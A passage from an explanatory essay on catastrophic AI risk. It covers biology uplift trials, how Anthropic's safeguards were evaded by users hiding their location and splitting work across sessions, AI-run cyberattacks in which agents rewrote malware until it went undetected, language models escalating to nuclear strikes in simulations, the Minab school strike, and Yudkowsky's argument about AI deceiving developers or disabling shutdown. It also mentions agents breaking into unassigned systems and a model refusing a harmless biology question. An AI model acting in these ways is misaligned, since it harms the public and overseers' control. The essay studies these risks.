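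Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some other results suggested a benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of people with AI succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the others, and they succeeded about six days earlier. The group with AI also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The uncertainty was large, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

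The trial was too small to settle the question. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. Subject experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of prediction, had expected 12 and 27 per cent. Because so few participants succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its results make a fivefold effect very unlikely, but not a twofold one.

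The result for the group without AI is also worrying, because about one novice in fifteen completed the core tasks with only the internet to help. But these novices had a fully equipped laboratory with the materials in stock, some of the tasks were simpler than the real ones, and they didn't have to combine the steps into a complete project. An actual attacker would have to solve those problems too.

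### Why high test scores and small uplift can both be true

Participants who could use the model that had outscored 94 per cent of virologists did no better than people without it. One explanation is that experts write the test questions, and they know which details matter and how to phrase a question precisely. A novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong or incomplete.

Some knowledge is also hard to convey in text. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video shows what a technique looks like. Two in five participants with AI never uploaded a picture to it. Those who used AI more did not do better in the cell task, which suggests that skill in using it mattered more than how much they used it. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced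 that it would have helped.

Good advice also achieves less in a long project, because later steps can still fail. Suppose a novice plans correctly half the time and then succeeds at the hands-on work one time in ten. Perfect advice on planning would raise the overall chance of success only from 5 to 10 per cent, but a test that covered only planning would show a rise from 50 to 100 per cent.

Many people took the trial as evidence that hands-on skill is the real obstacle. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) casts doubt on this. The team, from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reviewed the participants' chat logs and notebooks and found that the models had often given bad advice. In one task, the original analysis implied that 56 people with AI had made the right choices on paper and that only 12 of them (21 per cent) had then succeeded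 in the laboratory. The notebooks showed that only 29 had followed a workable plan, so the success rate for the hands-on work could have been as high as 41 per cent.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the most consequential mistakes and handle badly worded questions much better. They conclude that a new trial could find greater uplift. The 41 per cent figure may be too high for novices in general, because the people who arrived at a workable plan were probably more able or more careful than the rest. Even so, the small effect measured in 2025 is not a reliable guide to how much AI can help novices at the end of 2026.

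Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), another SecureBio team, doubt that inexperience was ever much of a barrier. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, they argue that the simplest forms of biological misuse require only basic laboratory skills. If so, relying on beginners' inexperience to prevent misuse is risky. But most of the novices in Active Site's trial failed at fairly basic work despite eight weeks of practice, so inexperience does seem to stop many people, at least for a while.

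Trials like this take too long to keep up with the technology. *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, published by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends running one every six months. It also points out that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect outside the laboratory. Participants may try less hard than a determined terrorist would, but they have a stocked laboratory, which a terrorist would not have.

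Greater skill would increase the danger by a smaller factor. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. Presumably they expected motive, materials and luck to remain obstacles. If the risk in Sotos's formula also doubled, the median survival time would fall by half, from 231 years to about 116.

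### Trained scientists and the newest models

Trained biologists are far fewer than novices but have less to learn, so AI could make them dangerous first, since it may only need to fill a gap or two in their knowledge. Most of the evidence about them comes from AI developers, who until recently did little testing of how much AI helps people acquire biological weapons. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed such a trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without help from one of Anthropic's Claude models that had no safeguards.

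Anthropic's assessments have become more worrying since then. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stricter protections against help with weapons of mass destruction, but described this as a precaution. Its April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview included two trials with human participants, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic scenario. *Section 2*, a third party's summary of the results, reports that average scores in the virology trial ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for the new model working as an agent. Participants with the new model averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those with an older one. That is a large improvement, but a plan with four critical failures would presumably not work.

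By September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 had concluded that the model could help people make known chemical or biological weapons, but could not replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need to create a new one. The first conclusion matters more for N because people already know how to make these weapons. The second suggests that a model's help is still not enough for the worst cases.

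The reassuring part of this assessment rests on narrow evidence. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence, points out that most of it comes from exercises in which the model failed to show expert judgement. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. With so few, a different choice of experts might have changed the conclusion.

Anthropic stopped five cases of suspicious biological research in 2026, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the trained scientists involved got around a ban on users from their regions and disguised the purpose of their work. One of them wanted help with a grant application for experiments on the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes spread. Anthropic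 was not sure what the scientists intended, and legitimate researchers might also hide their location to get access to a banned tool. The cases are evidence that capable people want AI's help with sensitive biology, but only weak evidence about P, which depends on what those people intend.

### How well safeguards restrict dangerous help

Developers try to keep N down by making their models refuse dangerous requests. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced a system that passes questions on some risky topics to a weaker model. It affected fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, but it also caught harmless requests. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that by August, false alarms in biology had led Anthropic to cut the number of blocks by about 85 per cent. Virology and toxicology stayed off limits.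 In November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), everyone could use Fable, which has strong safeguards, while organisations in biomedicine and cybersecurity could apply for Mythos.

Such safeguards apply only to models that the developer runs on its own computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, and the best of these are only months behind the leading closed models. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) put a harmless question about preparing medical samples to several models. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. All the open-weight models answered, and an expert rated the best two answers above that of Claude Opus 5, an earlier model that did answer. One of those two answers cost five cents. The result suggests that refusals by the best-guarded models cannot keep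 biological knowledge scarce for long, but a test with one harmless question and one judge does not show that the open models would help with a weapon.

Withholding specialised tools may also become less effective. Some scientists publish a description of a biological AI program but keep the program private, partly to prevent misuse. These programs are close to what Sotos meant by savants. In *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a test it built to measure whether AI agents can recreate such programs from limited public information. If they can, withholding a program keeps it only from people who lack a good agent.

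Other defences do not depend on the model. Companies that make DNA to order can screen those orders, but AI threatened to make dangerous ones harder to recognise. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) tested four screening programs after their makers strengthened them against this. Two exceeded the standard in US guidance without further changes, and upgrades improved the others. Horvitz still calls for new approaches, because AI's design abilities will keep improving. Screening also protects only against people who order from companies that screen.

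### Weapons that already have a builder

AI's contribution is easier to see where people already have the hardware. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes six cases related to conventional weapons, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The group in Yemen, which was working on guided rockets and ballistic missiles, used Claude in place of human software engineers, with one copy writing code, another doing research and a third checking the results. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. In Russia, a small freelance team was building software for a swarm of attack drones that would choose their targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision.

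These people had their own expertise and equipment, and AI supplied programming labour. That fits Sotos's description of a human and a machine sharing the work, although a rocket or a drone swarm is far from enough to end civilisation. The Yemeni case also shows that a developer's control is limited. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but others got through because the group hid its purpose and spread the work over many sessions. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built a simulation toolkit that worked without Claude.

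### Cyberattacks run largely by AI

Cybercrime offers better evidence about N than biology does, because attackers are already using AI on a large scale. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to carry out cyberattacks, not just to get advice on them. Anthropic believes the group worked for the Chinese state. The group tried to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases.

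A year later this was no longer unusual. Anthropic found spies, criminals and political activists working the same way in the cases it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of them, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and looked through what it had stolen. One person could now run a campaign that would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. The Associated Press report carried by the radio station WDBO quotes this conclusion.

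One group, which Anthropic links to Russian intelligence, targeted more than twenty organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It stole data from makers of drone parts, and more than 300,000 national identity records in North Africa. Criminals connected with a collective called ShinyHunters used one software company to reach the data of about 200 of its customers. In another of their attacks, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login credentials from more than forty companies in about 34 hours. In one break-in, the attackers went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

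AI has clearly increased the number of people who can carry out a serious cyberattack, but it is less clear whether it has increased the number who could cause a catastrophe. These attackers wanted money or secrets, and extortionists need victims who can still pay. The nearest thing to an attack on infrastructure was a claim by some of the criminals that they could control the current in electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers. Interfering with many chargers at once might disturb a power grid, but there is no indication that they tried.

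Killing ten million people through computers alone would probably require a long interruption of electricity, water or food supplies across a large area. Sotos himself calls it debatable whether a loss of networked systems could end civilisation, because people lived well in 1995 without depending on a global internet. That comparison somewhat understates the risk, because people in 1995 still had the paper records, local stocks and trained staff to manage without it, and a sudden failure now would leave no time to rebuild them. But a cyberattack does not spread from person to person like a disease, and engineers can often restart equipment or restore data from backups. Biology therefore remains the more plausible route to the largest catastrophes.

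All of the misuse in Anthropic's cyber cases involved models weaker than Fable and Mythos, its most capable. The safeguards on the strongest models may be working, but attackers may also have had no need to get past them. Anthropic can also observe only what people do with its own models. One of the Chinese weapons researchers was running another model privately alongside Claude, and a cyberattacker could do the same. People instigated the misuse in these cases, unlike the incidents of 2026 in which agents broke into systems that nobody had told them to attack.

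### Whether AI favours attack or defence

If AI helped attackers and defenders equally, N could rise without much increase in the danger. Sotos thinks attackers will stay ahead in biology. A microbe can spread widely before anyone has developed and distributed a countermeasure. Damaging a living thing takes less understanding than repairing it, and treatments, unlike weapons, have to be safe. Attackers also have many methods to choose from, and defenders have to be ready for all of them.

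These are strong reasons, and the first is the most serious. AI may speed up the design of a vaccine, but factories still have to make billions of doses and people have to accept them. Sotos says less about defences that don't depend on knowing the disease in advance, such as clean indoor air, protective masks and early detection, which would narrow the attacker's choices. An engineered epidemic is also a poor weapon for anyone who wants to survive or to spare their own side. This keeps P low for most governments and many terrorists, but it does not deter someone who wants to kill indiscriminately.

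In cybersecurity, AI could end up favouring either attackers or defenders. Defenders used to slow attackers down by learning to recognise their tools, which forced the attackers to build new ones. The Russian group had AI agents test its malware against security products and rewrite it until it went undetected. Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted the burden back onto defenders. It also describes criminals who race to exploit a known flaw before everyone has installed the fix, and AI speeds up that race.

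Unlike doctors, people who defend software can copy a repair to millions of machines at almost no cost. An AI that finds flaws for an attacker can also find them for the software's makers. One system, for example, found nearly a thousand flaws in the core of Linux. AI developers can also give defenders a head start. When Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, it gave a version with fewer cyber safeguards only to a small group of security specialists and infrastructure providers, in collaboration with the US government.

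The value of a head start depends on how quickly defenders use it. A large software company may repair a flaw within days, but a hospital or water company with old equipment may take years, and some devices cannot be updated at all. Attackers therefore probably gain more at first, especially against organisations with small budgets. Defenders could gain more in the long run if AI removes most flaws before software goes on sale and owners replace equipment that cannot be updated. Open-weight models limit how long the head start lasts, because attackers may be able to download a model with similar abilities a few months after defenders get them.

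## Harm from many AI systems and from reliance on them

A catastrophe may not require a malicious person or a misaligned AI. Many AI systems, even if none were superintelligent, could each do roughly what their owners want and still together leave society fragile or leave people with no say in how it runs.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Under the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe would be a single abrupt event, such as a superintelligence seizing power. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions would gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until some trigger caused an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which no single emission matters much but the total may do permanent damage.

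Her causal account of the accumulative hypothesis comes from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex whole affect each other. It has four steps:

1. **Perturbation.** Something goes wrong locally. For example, one AI model has a software bug, or corrupted data gets into another.
2. **Propagation.** The problem spreads through connections, as when the failure of one power station overloads others on the same grid.
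3. **Amplification.** The effects grow as they spread. One AI system may build on another's mistakes, or a feedback loop may form. For example, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance.
4. **Transition.** Past a critical threshold, a small further disturbance quickly changes the whole system, much as a glass under rising pressure suddenly shatters.

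A simple model, which is not Kasirzadeh's, shows why a threshold might exist. Suppose that each failure causes r further failures on average. One initial failure then leads to an average total of

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

failures, as long as r is below 1. If r is 0.5, the total is 2. At 0.9 it is 10, and at 0.99 it is 100. Once r reaches 1, the sum has no limit. Society could therefore become steadily more fragile for years with little visible effect, and then suffer enormous damage from an ordinary fault. The model assumes that r stays the same during the cascade and that nobody intervenes.

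Kasirzadeh illustrates her account with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have made rational public debate almost impossible, and mass surveillance has destroyed trust in governments. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, governments fail to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

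The trigger in this story, blackouts across three continents, would be a disaster even for a healthy society, so the story doesn't show how much the earlier erosion contributed. A better example would use a shock that society could absorb today but not after twenty years of accumulated damage.

It is also unclear why the collapse would be permanent, since earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19, which soon disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread quickly, but most of them recovered. Interconnection also lets unaffected regions help the others. The accumulative hypothesis is therefore more convincing about catastrophe than about existential catastrophe, and Kasirzadeh allows for a weaker version that concerns only catastrophe.

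The hypothesis is about how harms combine, so a long list of separate AI harms would not be evidence for it. Kasirzadeh calls for monitoring to measure compounding effects and detect early signs of instability, and for simulations that researchers can check against historical data. If she is right, then as reliance on AI grows, shocks of a given size should do more damage, spread more often between sectors, and take longer to repair. Recovery times that stayed the same or shortened would count against her. She acknowledges that researchers do not yet know how to tell when a system is close to a threshold.

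### The crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets offer a well-documented case of automated systems reacting to each other faster than people could follow. On 6 May 2010, an investor set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts to protect against a fall in share prices. E-mini contracts are futures that track the S&P 500 index of large American companies, and these were worth $4.1 billion, according to the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010). The investor left the sale to an algorithm, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. It sold at a rate equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and took only 20 minutes.

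The algorithm in effect treated trading volume as a measure of how much the market could absorb. But high-frequency traders, whose programs can buy and sell within fractions of a second, were buying the contracts and quickly reselling them, often to each other. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the algorithm would sell 900 in the next. If the traders' programs then raised volume to 20,000 by trading the same contracts among themselves, the algorithm would sell 1,800, even though no new long-term buyers had arrived.

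As prices fell, many firms stopped trading. So few buyers remained that some securities sold at prices that Finextra's *Flash in the pan?* calls absurd. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reported that the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, dropped nearly 1,000 points in minutes. American authorities later said a trader in London had contributed by placing large orders he meant to cancel, so the algorithm was probably not the only cause.

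Prices recovered almost as fast as they had fallen. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the futures for five seconds, buyers returned, and the Dow regained most of its losses that afternoon. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of the most extreme trades.

These programs were far simpler than modern AI, and testing each one separately would probably not have revealed the danger. The crash is strong evidence that connected automated systems can spread and amplify a disturbance, but not that the damage would last, because the exchange could halt the market and people still knew roughly what the shares were worth. A similar cascade in a power grid or a war would be harder to undo because it could kill people.

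### Gradual disempowerment

In the 2010 crash, automated systems caused harm by malfunctioning together. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their future even if AI systems work well and none attempts a takeover.

They argue that economies and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People influence them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Economies and states also depend on people's work and cooperation, which gives those in charge a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI replaces human work, this dependence disappears, along with much of people's deliberate influence.

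In the United States, workers have received about 60 per cent of economic output as pay for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of output. Firms largely make what people want because people earn wages and spend them. If AI did most of the work, money would no longer go mainly to workers, and firms would have less reason to make what workers want unless governments redistributed income on an unprecedented scale.

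States need their citizens to pay taxes and to serve as officials, police and soldiers. A government cannot mistreat its soldiers too badly, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues note that "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes, tend to be less responsive to their citizens. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies and had an automated police force would need its citizens even less. The comparison suggests that such a state might also become less responsive, but this is not inevitable. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, although it still needs its citizens' labour.

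Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about culture. Harmful ideologies have been limited because a community that adopts a sufficiently destructive one tends to fail, and the ideology then loses its followers. An ideology that AI systems produced and spread among themselves would not be limited in this way.

Competition drives reliance on AI. A company that insists on human supervision loses business to one that doesn't, and countries face similar pressure from their rivals. Solving the problem in one area can also make it worse in another. For example, a government could tax AI companies and give everyone an income, but people would then depend on the government for money when it no longer needed their work or taxes.

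The outcome could be relative disempowerment, in which people live well but have little say, or absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer afford land, energy or even food because AI-run businesses outbid them. Power-seeking by many separate AIs could make either outcome more likely, but both could happen without it.

This risk requires AI that can compete with people at almost every kind of work, including policing and war. That is a much higher standard than having one dangerous skill, though still below Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. AI in 2026 does not meet that standard. If AI goes from its present level to superintelligence within a few years, there may also be little time for a gradual process. No single developer has to fail, because even if every company built AI that faithfully followed instructions, customers could still use it to replace people. Greater care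 inside each company would therefore not remove the risk.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest checking for disempowerment by measuring AI's share of economic output, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how complex laws are becoming. A falling labour share would not by itself show disempowerment, because voters might still be able to tax AI profits and spend the money as they chose. The argument would be better supported if governments also became less responsive as they needed workers less.

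The most direct evidence so far concerns individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of conversations with AI assistants, found users who treated the AI as an authority, and some who apparently followed its scripts for personal decisions word for word. The potential for disempowerment rose over time in user feedback data, though the cause is uncertain. These findings are concerning, but a person who relies too much on a chatbot can stop using it, which may be much harder for a state or company that has reorganised itself around AI.

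### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) applies the idea of gradual disempowerment to armed forces and warns that human control over military systems could shrink so subtly that nobody notices until people have already given up their authority.

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers tested five language models in simulated crises. In each simulation, eight copies of one model played different countries for 14 days and chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to starting a conflict. Every model was prone to sudden escalation, in some cases to nuclear weapons, and the researchers found no predictable pattern. In another experiment, which also covered alliances and cooperation, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta,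 escalated far more than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a government's choice of model could matter a great deal.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) studied whether the language of a prompt affects a model's decision. In its scenario, two fictional countries compete for a resource called "oranium", and each chooses a level of pressure from 0 to 10 in every round. Only one has nuclear weapons, which it can launch at level 10. When the researchers asked directly about nuclear use, several models refused to answer. When they presented the same decision as a move in an academic game, all nine models took part. Refusals in a chat window are therefore weak evidence of how a model would behave inside military planning software, where the same decision might appear as a technical exercise.

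The game rewards a nuclear strike, because the country that launches wins and its opponent cannot retaliate. A model that launches in the game would not necessarily recommend attacking a nuclear power. Better reasoning would not necessarily make models safer, either. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) found that frontier models reasoned in sophisticated ways during simulated nuclear crises, but skilled human strategists have also started wars.

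A language model could influence a nuclear launch decision by summarising the intelligence or ranking the options for a leader who has only minutes to decide. The leader would formally be in charge but might have no time to catch the model's mistakes. This is a more realistic danger than a model deciding whether to launch, which no nuclear-armed state is known to allow. Simulations in which models make every decision are of little use for assessing this danger, because it depends on how people use the model's advice.

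### The strike on the school in Minab

People already use AI to help select targets for conventional weapons. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had reported at least 175 deaths.

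In the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of Palantir's Maven Smart System software. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also identifies the unit best placed to strike a target and proposes ways to attack.

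Press accounts differ on how much AI contributed to the mistake. In March, Albergotti reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) that former officials and others familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts. The school was inside a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard that had probably been on an American target list for years. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but the analysts either missed the changes or failed to update the database. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that one analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the note and the military's computer systems did not share data.

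A later Bloomberg investigation, relayed by Erfan (2026) in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, gave AI a larger role. Bloomberg's sources, officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review, blamed the strike on flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. Erfan's headline overstates these findings, since AI was only one of several causes they named.

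Reports also differ on the role of Anthropic's Claude, which was part of Maven. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while Albergotti describes it as a tool for scanning and summarising documents. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive role in selecting the target.

Palantir does not accept responsibility for how Maven is used. One of the company's executives told the BBC that the armed forces using the software are accountable for what they do with it, Dataconomy reports.

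The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. The public still does not know what Maven displayed about the school, whether anyone asked for a computer comparison of old and new images, or how long the reviewers spent on this target. The military may not always know either. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that when journalists asked about a different strike, a spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether AI had played a part.

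The main accounts are compatible. People probably made the original error, and heavy reliance on AI may have made it less likely that anyone would catch it. Striking 1,000 targets in a day means striking one about every 86 seconds. That isn't the time spent on each target, because many people work in parallel and prepare targets in advance, but it shows how much checking there was to do. Albergotti points out that AI could have prevented the disaster, since an internet search would have found the school.

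AI can make each strike more accurate and still increase the total number of errors. If software halved the error rate but allowed an army to hit ten times as many targets, the army would make five times as many errors. However, Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven had made targeting more accurate or reduced harm.

After the strike, US Central Command tightened its procedures and made more use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. These changes could prevent similar errors, but checking with a second system would not help much if it used the same outdated database. The campaign also had nothing like the automatic halt that stopped futures trading in the 2010 crash. Hudson (2026) notes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that no rule requires a pause or an independent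 audit after grave harm to civilians.

### Whether slow harm leaves time to correct it

Reliance on AI could cause harm without leading to catastrophe if people respond in time. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe feedback that makes the harm worse but leave out feedback that would slow it. People who lose their jobs or influence tend to resist. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers have bargained for limits on AI. Workers displaced by AI are often highly skilled, which may help them organise. Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI in different ways, so a uniform worldwide decline is unlikely.

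This is a strong objection to any account in which society drifts passively towards disaster. But resistance does not always work, and Jedlička concedes that the effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Serious conflict over AI could also do great damage.

Before Jedlička's critique, Kulveit and colleagues had argued that the process may remove the means of correcting it. Time helps only if people notice the problem and are able and willing to act. They may not notice if the economy is growing and they live comfortably. They may be unable to act because a strike has no force against an employer who doesn't need the strikers, and a hospital cannot simply switch off its software once it has lost the staff who could work without it. A country may be unwilling to act if it expects its rivals to keep using AI and overtake it.

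These are good reasons to expect correction to become harder, but they don't show that it would become impossible. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, disempowerment is permanent only if people also lose every realistic means of regaining influence. A hospital can train new staff, and a government that still needs human soldiers and technicians has to consider what they will accept. Correction would become permanently impossible only if AI replaced such people in every major country, which is likely to happen much later than the automation of office work. Until then, people would have opportunities to reverse course, though waiting would make it harder.

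Opportunities for correction offer less protection against a sudden cascade of failures. Fragility may build up over decades, but the collapse itself could take only days and kill millions, even if society later recovered. People would have to make corrections before the trigger, while the systems still appeared to be working well, for example by setting up manual backups that keep one failure from causing the next.

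## Why a failed first attempt might be impossible to correct

Engineers usually make a technology safe by studying how it fails. When a bridge collapses or an aircraft crashes, investigators look for the cause so that later designs can avoid it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argues that this method will stop working for AI, because at some point a single failure will be so severe that nobody will be able to apply the lesson.

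### The argument in 2022 and in 2026

In his June 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argued that developers have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run an AI intelligent enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. One of his examples is an AI that gets onto the internet without permission and pays somebody to assemble microscopic machines it has designed. Another is an AI that can hack enough computers to build something smarter than itself. He thinks that with unlimited retries, people would work out which ideas about alignment succeed, perhaps within a hundred years, and that most of the danger comes from not having those retries.

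His standard of success was low. He said he would accept an AI that carried out some hugely important task with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He did not ask for a proof of safety or an AI with perfect values.

Yudkowsky accepted that developers can learn from weaker systems, but he doubted that they would learn enough. They have to train AI where mistakes are survivable, and its good behaviour then has to carry over to conditions where mistakes are fatal. Some problems may not appear until an AI is dangerous. For instance, an AI cannot behave well in order to deceive its developers until it is capable of deception. Yudkowsky guessed that this problem appears about as early as the average one. If so, roughly half the problems of aligning a superintelligence would first appear after AI had become able to hide them.

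Yudkowsky returned to the subject on 4 May 2026 with *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* ("ASI" means artificial superintelligence). He suggested the word "irretrievability" because people kept misunderstanding the phrase "one shot". Some took it to mean that a superintelligence would win instantly, and others that experiments on weaker AI teach nothing. He rejected both readings. He also noted that a project can be irretrievable as a whole even if many of its parts are not. A shoe company can redesign a shoe many times, but its founders usually get only one chance at the company before the money runs out.

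The argument has four premises:

1. At some point, one or more AI systems will be able to take over the world or do permanent damage.
2. If developers have failed to make those systems safe by then, nobody will be able to undo the result.
3. Lessons from weaker systems will not carry over well enough to prevent such a failure.
4. The failure is not very unlikely.

Someone can accept the first two claims and still be optimistic. An AI that could take over the world might be safe because developers had learned enough from earlier AIs, or because alignment turned out to be easy.

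### Viking 1, Mars Observer and the Maginot Line

Yudkowsky's 2026 essay relies on three historical failures. The first is Viking 1, a NASA lander that worked on Mars for six years. Its engineers could not repair it in person, so they had designed it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a correction. NASA never regained contact.

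A means of correction therefore helps only with failures that leave it intact. Developers can retrain a misaligned AI or switch it off, but not if the AI has already copied itself elsewhere or disabled the switch. One reader objected that the Viking mistake was avoidable, since engineers could have found it by testing the update on Earth. This is a fair criticism of using Viking as an example of an unforeseeable mistake, but the mistake was still permanent.

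NASA's Mars Observer, which cost $813 million, is a better example of a failure that testing missed. It launched in September 1992, and NASA lost contact with it 11 months later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve during the flight, collected in the pipes and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had flown earlier probes, had test chambers that imitated space, and knew the relevant physics almost exactly. But no test on Earth had reproduced 11 months of slow leakage without gravity. Yudkowsky argues that developers understand the inside of an AI far less well than NASA understood valves, and that the change from a harmless AI to a superintelligent one will be much greater than the change from a test chamber to space.

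NASA could not recover these missions, but it went on to land other probes on Mars. Yudkowsky uses the Maginot Line, the forts that France began building along its borders in 1929, as an example in which the loser could not start again. French commanders left a gap at the Ardennes forest. They expected a German army to need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through it, which would give them time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the Germans came through faster than that, and France fell without a chance to extend the forts and try again.

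Several readers corrected this account. One, citing the historian Bret Devereaux, explained that the forts were meant to push a German attack north into the Low Countries, where the French army could meet it in one decisive battle and avoid another long war of attrition. The forts did this, but France lost the battle, and the consequences were worse than its leaders had expected because they had underestimated Germany's aims. Another reader emphasised German innovations, such as the gliders and new explosive charges used to capture the Belgian fortress of Eben-Emael. Someone replied that the attack through the Ardennes was still enough to lose France the war, and that French commanders had dismissed war games that pointed to it.

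The corrections do not affect Yudkowsky's point that France had no second try, but they change the lesson about safeguards. The forts did what their builders intended, and France lost because of errors in the rest of its plan. An AI safeguard could likewise work as designed while the failure happened somewhere it did not cover.

Germany also had only one attempt at the war, and its plan for defeating France succeeded. A failure is more serious when there is only one try, but that doesn't make it likely. Yudkowsky picked the three failures to illustrate his argument, so they cannot show how often first attempts fail.

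A reader who used to be an aerospace engineer supplied better evidence on how often first attempts fail. Through about 2009, roughly half of all cubesats, small satellites often built by universities and other newcomers, never made contact after launch or failed within days. The rate later fell to around 20 per cent, partly because newcomers could buy parts that had already worked in space. So beginners' first attempts do often fail, but other people's experience can make them much safer.

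### When a try is both first and critical

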